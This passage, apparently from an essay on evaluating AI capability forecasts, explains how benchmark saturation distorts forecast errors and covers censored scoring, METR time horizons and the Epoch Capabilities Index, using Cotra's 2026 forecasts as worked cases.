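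This check can miss a failure if the score has risen a long way. In the worked example with a starting score of 50 percent and an actual rise of 4 logits a year, a forecast of no change would have missed by 50 points after two years. The forecaster missed by only 1.8 points, which looks excellent. In logits, however, the forecaster missed by 4 and the no-change forecast by 8, so the forecaster had predicted only half of the rise.

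The analyst can also compare the dates on which the forecast and the actual score passed a chosen level. The forecaster in the worked examples expected the score to reach 90 percent after 13 months. It took 7 months when progress was fast and 26 when it was slow. These errors of 6 and 13 months don't shrink as the benchmark saturates, so this check reveals both failures. The check needs frequent results, though, because one new score a year isn't enough to date the crossing to within a few months.

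### Why logits alone do not solve the problem

Scoring every forecast in logits would expose the failures in both worked examples if the benchmark scores were exact, but measured scores near 100 percent are rarely precise enough for this to work.

A forecast of 99 percent for a score of 99.5 percent has a logit error of −0.70. On a test of 200 questions, this is the difference between two wrong answers and one. If the true score is 99.5 percent, the test needs about 1,650 questions for an error of this size to be twice the standard error of the logit.

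Averaging errors in logits can create a different problem by giving too much weight to small misses near 100 percent. In the first pooled example, the four one-point misses have logit errors of −0.70 each and the 20-point miss has an error of −0.85, so all five forecasts count as about equally wrong. That may be correct if the old benchmarks have thousands of reliable questions. But if they have 100 questions each, four of the five errors depend on whether a model got one or two questions wrong.

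The first worked example also gives logit errors that no ordinary test could measure. A model with a true score of 99.97 percent has about an 85 percent chance of answering every question correctly on a 500-question test. If it does, the analyst learns only that the true score is probably above 99.2 percent, the lower end of the Wilson interval. Since the score was 50 percent two years earlier, it probably rose by at least 2.4 logits a year. This is good evidence that the forecast of 2 logits a year was too low, but the analyst can't tell from it that the actual rate was 4.

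### Treating saturated outcomes as one-sided evidence

We can therefore sometimes tell from a saturated outcome that a forecast was too low, but not by how much. Many psychological and medical tests also have ceiling effects, where a large share of people get the maximum score (Wang and Li, 2025, *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*). The Tobit model handles this by assuming that each person has an underlying value that can lie above the ceiling, so a maximum score means only that the value is at least as high as the ceiling.

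*Robustness of statistical methods*, a study of ceiling and floor effects, distinguishes this approach, censoring, from truncation, which discards values beyond the limit. Dropping saturated benchmarks from a backtest is truncation. Censoring keeps them but uses only the fact that their scores passed the limit.

For single-number forecasts, the analyst can choose a limit c, lower every forecast and score above c to c, and then measure the difference:

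censored error = min(f, c) − min(a, c)

With a limit of 95 percent, a forecast of 88.1 for an actual score of 98.2 has a censored error of −6.9 points, or −0.94 logits. The analyst should report this as a miss of at least that size, since the full error in the worked example was −2 logits. If the forecast and the score are both above the limit, the censored error is zero and the benchmark can't be used to judge the forecast. The two misses of 1.8 points at the ends of the worked examples are both cases of this kind. The analyst should count such cases separately, because averaging in the zeros would make the method look more accurate.

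The limit should depend on the size of the test and on what was known about its ceiling at the forecast origin. If a reliable logit needs at least ten failures, the limit is 95 percent on a test of 200 questions and 98 percent on a test of 500. Evidence of faulty questions would lower the limit.

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to give extreme outcomes more weight when forecasts are single numbers. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) shows how to emphasise one range of outcomes without discarding any cases. The absolute censored error applies the same principle, putting all the emphasis on scores below the limit. Forecasters can't improve their expected result by reporting something other than their median, so this measure avoids the bias that comes from dropping benchmarks.

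Forecasts given as distributions allow a fuller comparison. If the benchmark score is below the limit, the analyst uses the ordinary log score. If it is at or above the limit, the forecast is scored as −ln P, where P is the probability the forecaster gave to reaching the limit. Suppose three forecasters use bell-shaped curves on the logit scale, with different centres but the same standard deviation of 1, and the benchmark score ends above a limit of 95 percent.

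| Centre of forecast | Probability of reaching 95% | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | 17% | 1.76 |
| 98.2% | 85% | 0.16 |
| 99.97% | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores clearly worse than the other two, whose scores are nearly the same even though the centres of their forecasts are 4 logits apart. The analyst therefore needs other benchmarks to find out whether the third forecaster was too optimistic.

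Researchers disagree about how useful such rules are. Simulations by Lerch and colleagues raised doubts about whether the rules have any advantage over ordinary scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that they help when the analyst cares about only part of the range, because a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. This argument suits saturated benchmarks, since scores above the limit contain little usable information.

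Censoring assumes that the underlying value is continuous and extends beyond the measured range, according to *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, which tests Tobit models on simulated data and joint replacement records. This is plausible for a model's ability, but less so for a benchmark whose remaining tasks are all faulty. The study concludes that starting with a measure that has no ceiling is better than correcting for one afterwards.

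Even a measure with no fixed maximum, such as METR's time horizon, can run out of hard tasks. Estimating the time horizon requires enough long tasks that models sometimes fail. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that ran into this problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the prediction much too conservative. But the estimate's 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the task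 set was nearly saturated. The model could therefore have been barely ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours, or already far past the prediction for December.

If the analyst records any result above 16 hours as "at least 16", such a result would be evidence against a forecast of 10 hours, but it would barely help the analyst judge whether 24 or 40 was the better forecast. It would also be consistent with Cotra's original prediction, which gave a nearly 80 percent chance to a time horizon that long.

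METR has since changed the tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should let analysts distinguish between forecasts that the old set could only place above 16 hours. But the update also added more open-ended tasks, so an analyst who uses it to score an earlier forecast has to check that the old and new sets give similar results for models that both can measure.

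## Scoring forecasts on a common capability scale

METR dealt with its saturated task set by adding longer tasks. A capability scale similarly combines easy and hard benchmarks in a single measure, so the hard ones can still distinguish models that have saturated the easy ones. Forecasters can then predict a model's place on the scale instead of its score on one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed from the formula of Ho and colleagues, is one such scale.

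### Joining benchmarks together

The formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), has one unknown for each model, its capability C, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty D and slope α. Ho and colleagues estimated them all together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, then chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

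The method works despite missing scores because some models have scores on both easy and hard benchmarks. In this invented example, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88.1% | 11.9% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 88.1% | 6 |

Model B's score on the easy benchmark has a logit of 2, so its capability is 2. Its score on the hard benchmark has a logit of −2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. Model C's score on the hard benchmark has a logit of 2, so its capability is 6. Model C would have scored about 99.8 percent on the easy benchmark, a score that is hard to distinguish from 99 or 100.

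One model in common isn't enough to put two benchmarks on the same scale if the slope is unknown. With a slope of 0.5, the same scores would put the hard benchmark's difficulty at 6 and model C's capability at 10. A second model with scores on both benchmarks would determine the slope, which is the rise in the hard benchmark's logit for each unit of capability.

The data don't determine the capability scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's index instead sets two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150.

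The current index also treats scores near the limits differently. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it assumes that the scores on a benchmark scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's standard deviation at 50 percent. If s is 10 points, the scatter is only 2.8 points at an expected score of 98 percent. A two-point miss there counts for much more than the same miss at 50 percent, but for less than it would in a fit to logits. This is the same compromise as minimising the binomial deviance. Epoch AI also clips scores to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

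### The trend and the check against time horizons

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capabilities of models that were the best when they came out. It rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the same as the 0.56-unit gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the statistical model 100 times, the median trend was 0.54. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the trend to 0.42, so the choice of period matters more than the choice of benchmarks.

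The method estimates capabilities without using release dates, so the roughly straight trend isn't built in. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 missed a change of pace and slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, became the most capable models. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose that cutoff as a hard case.

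They tested the scale against an outside measure by using it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They fitted a line on about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest, where R², the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.85. Predicting from the logit of the GPQA Diamond score instead gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. On the fitted line, a yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, or a doubling roughly every four months.

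This supports using a combined scale, although the individual benchmarks covered different and often smaller sets of models. The same check would be less convincing on today's index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the inputs, so the index is no longer separate from the measure it was used to predict.

### What an error on the scale means

If the formula holds, a forecast's logit error on any benchmark is the benchmark's slope times the error in capability:

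logit error = α × (forecast capability − actual capability)

Epoch AI reports the same difficulty for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, but a slope of 0.08 for the first and 0.21 for the second. A forecast 5 index points too low produces a logit error of −0.4 on WeirdML and −1.05 on ARC-AGI. A model's score rises from 20 to 80 percent over about 35 index points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Averaging logit errors over benchmarks therefore gives more weight to the steep ones. Dividing each error by its benchmark's slope removes the imbalance.

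An index error also converts easily to time. At the rate of 14 points a year in Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, a 5-point error is about four months of progress. But the outcome is itself an estimate. In that analysis, Claude Fable 5 scored an estimated 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so a forecast 2 or 3 points away from the estimate may still be correct.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration shows how to run a backtest this way. It compared eight trend curves on the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and a WeirdML index. It did not measure any forecast error in percentage points of a benchmark score.

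The study fitted its logistic model to the mathematics scores by minimising a loss equal to half the binomial deviance. For WeirdML, it rescaled accuracy between the guessing rate and each question's ceiling, set scores below the guessing rate to zero, and minimised squared error. Neither fit needs the logit of a perfect score, because both predict scores from ability instead of converting scores to logits.

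The study then fitted the trend curves to an expanding window of data and calculated root mean square error at several forecast horizons. It had chosen six months as the main horizon in advance. Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest did best overall on three of the measures, while a single line did best on WeirdML.

The backtest appears to break the rule that capability estimates must use the same cut-off date as the forecast. The estimates seem to come from a single fit to all the data, so the estimate for a model from 2024 would depend partly on results from 2025 and 2026.

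### From the scale back to one benchmark

In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that the best index score at the end of the year would be 169. The best score at the time was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra noted that 169 corresponded to about 85 percent on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, but expected perhaps 80 percent because progress would probably slow as the benchmark approached saturation.

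The curve that converts the index to a score already includes this slowdown. Suppose that it gave 40.7 percent, the best score at the end of 2025, for an index of 154, and 85 percent for 169. The slope would be 0.14, and the curve would run as follows:

| Index | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 154 | 41% | |
| 159 | 58% | 17 points |
| 164 | 74% | 16 points |
| 169 | 85% | 11 points |
| 174 | 92% | 7 points |

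Capability rises by the same amount in each row, but the last score gain is less than half the first. A forecaster who extended a straight line through past scores would need to lower the result for saturation, but a forecast that starts from the index already accounts for the ceiling, so Cotra's stated reason counts it twice. On this curve, a score of 80 percent corresponds to an index of about 166.5, so the adjustment removes two months of progress from the forecast.

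A better reason to go below 85 percent was that the curve levels off at 100, while Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 percent of FrontierMath problems were faulty. Multiplying 85 by 0.93 gives 79 percent, almost exactly Cotra's figure. The current index rescales scores for known error rates, so forecasters who use it must convert the result back to a published score.

Faulty problems mattered far more than that. The error rate was later put at 43 percent, so a model could have scored 80 or 85 percent on the original version only by matching wrong answers. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The curve above gives only 69 percent for its index of about 162.5.

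The faulty problems can explain all of the curve's large error. A score of 40.7 percent on the original version is 71 percent of the sound problems, and a curve with the same slope that starts from 71 percent reaches about 89 percent at an index of 162.5. This calculation is rough, since the slope would probably change too, but it suggests that the ceiling caused more of the error than the link between capability and scores did.

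### Abilities that don't move together

Critics of capability scales object that one number can't describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues accept this and give examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected for its capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models often showed the reverse pattern.

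They defend the single number by arguing that it predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, which is good enough for following general progress. A forecast of one benchmark has an extra source of error, because some variation in its scores isn't explained by the index and would remain even if the index were forecast perfectly.

An alternative is to measure capability with several numbers instead of one. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits ability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. But four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the dates at which models pass human levels by a few months to years. More axes describe models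 better, but more quantities must be estimated from the same scores, so each estimate is less certain.

### New benchmarks can look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. Low scores are weak evidence of where the steep part of the curve begins. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3. Models with capabilities of −1 and 0 will score 1.8 and 4.7 percent. A slope of 0.8 and a difficulty of 3.9 would give nearly the same scores, 1.9 and 4.2 percent, but the difficulties differ by 0.9 units, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 0.55 units a year. For a model with a capability of 3, the second curve predicts 33 percent, but the true score is 50 percent.

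Converting an index forecast into a score on a new benchmark will therefore tend to produce a forecast that is too low. This bias shrinks as better models arrive, but until then the forecast needs a wide interval. Cotra's forecast for FrontierMath Tier 4 came directly from the index, and forecasts of this kind are the most exposed to the bias.

The scale can measure better models only as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks. The index has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but Epoch AI can place a model on it only if at least four of the model's rescaled scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. By November 2026, the best score was 97 percent on GPQA Diamond and 100 percent on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4.

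### Scores that change after the forecast

Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change an old model's index. The set of benchmarks also changes. The index included 37 benchmarks when Cotra made the forecast, 41 in June 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 59 later. The table compares three editions, taken from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the September analysis and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page.

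| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | 153 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 150.3 | 151 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 | 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 146.9 | 148 |

Most of the changes are within the published margins of error, but they can still change the result of a close comparison. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 was 2 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and by September it was slightly ahead. The estimated trend also fell from 15.5 to 14 points a year, partly because the later analysis fitted a separate line to reasoning models.

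The two fixed models keep the numbers in a familiar range, but an error in the estimated gap between them shifts other models' scores. If new data showed that the underlying gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 5 percent larger, and nothing else changed, a model at 173 would drop to 171.

The error in Cotra's forecast of 169 depends on the edition used to score it. In the September edition, the best score was 162.5, nearly 3 points below the trend line, and the forecast looked slightly too high. In the November edition, the best score was 173, so the forecast was 4 points too low with a month left. Cotra expected a score 15 points above Gemini 3 Pro, but the gap in the November edition is 20 points, so the forecast is 5 points too low when measured as a rise. The error equals three to four months of progress, depending on the method. The result is not very surprising, because the September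 trend line gave a 90 percent interval of about 165 to 175 for late November.

A forecasting question should therefore specify which edition will be used to resolve it. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person running the market can adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous. For a backtest, it is safer to fit the method to an edition published no later than the forecast origin, take the outcome from one named later edition, and compare score increases from the same starting model as well as score levels.

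### Units that depend on the formula

Epoch AI says that the index is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the spacing of the scale comes from the sigmoid, and other curves fit about as well. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which had an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the sigmoid. Going from 88 to 98 percent takes the same gain in capability as going from 50 to 60 on the straight line, but almost five times as much on the sigmoid.

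The formula can therefore affect whether progress looks steady or accelerating, and how large a forecast error is. It can also change which of two forecasts counts as closer, though again only when one is too high and the other too low.

Measuring errors in dates avoids this problem, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the day the best model passed a given level. Cotra expected the best index score to be 169 at the end of December. It was 162.5 on 1 September and 173 in November, so if the two editions of the index are comparable, models passed 169 between one and four months early.
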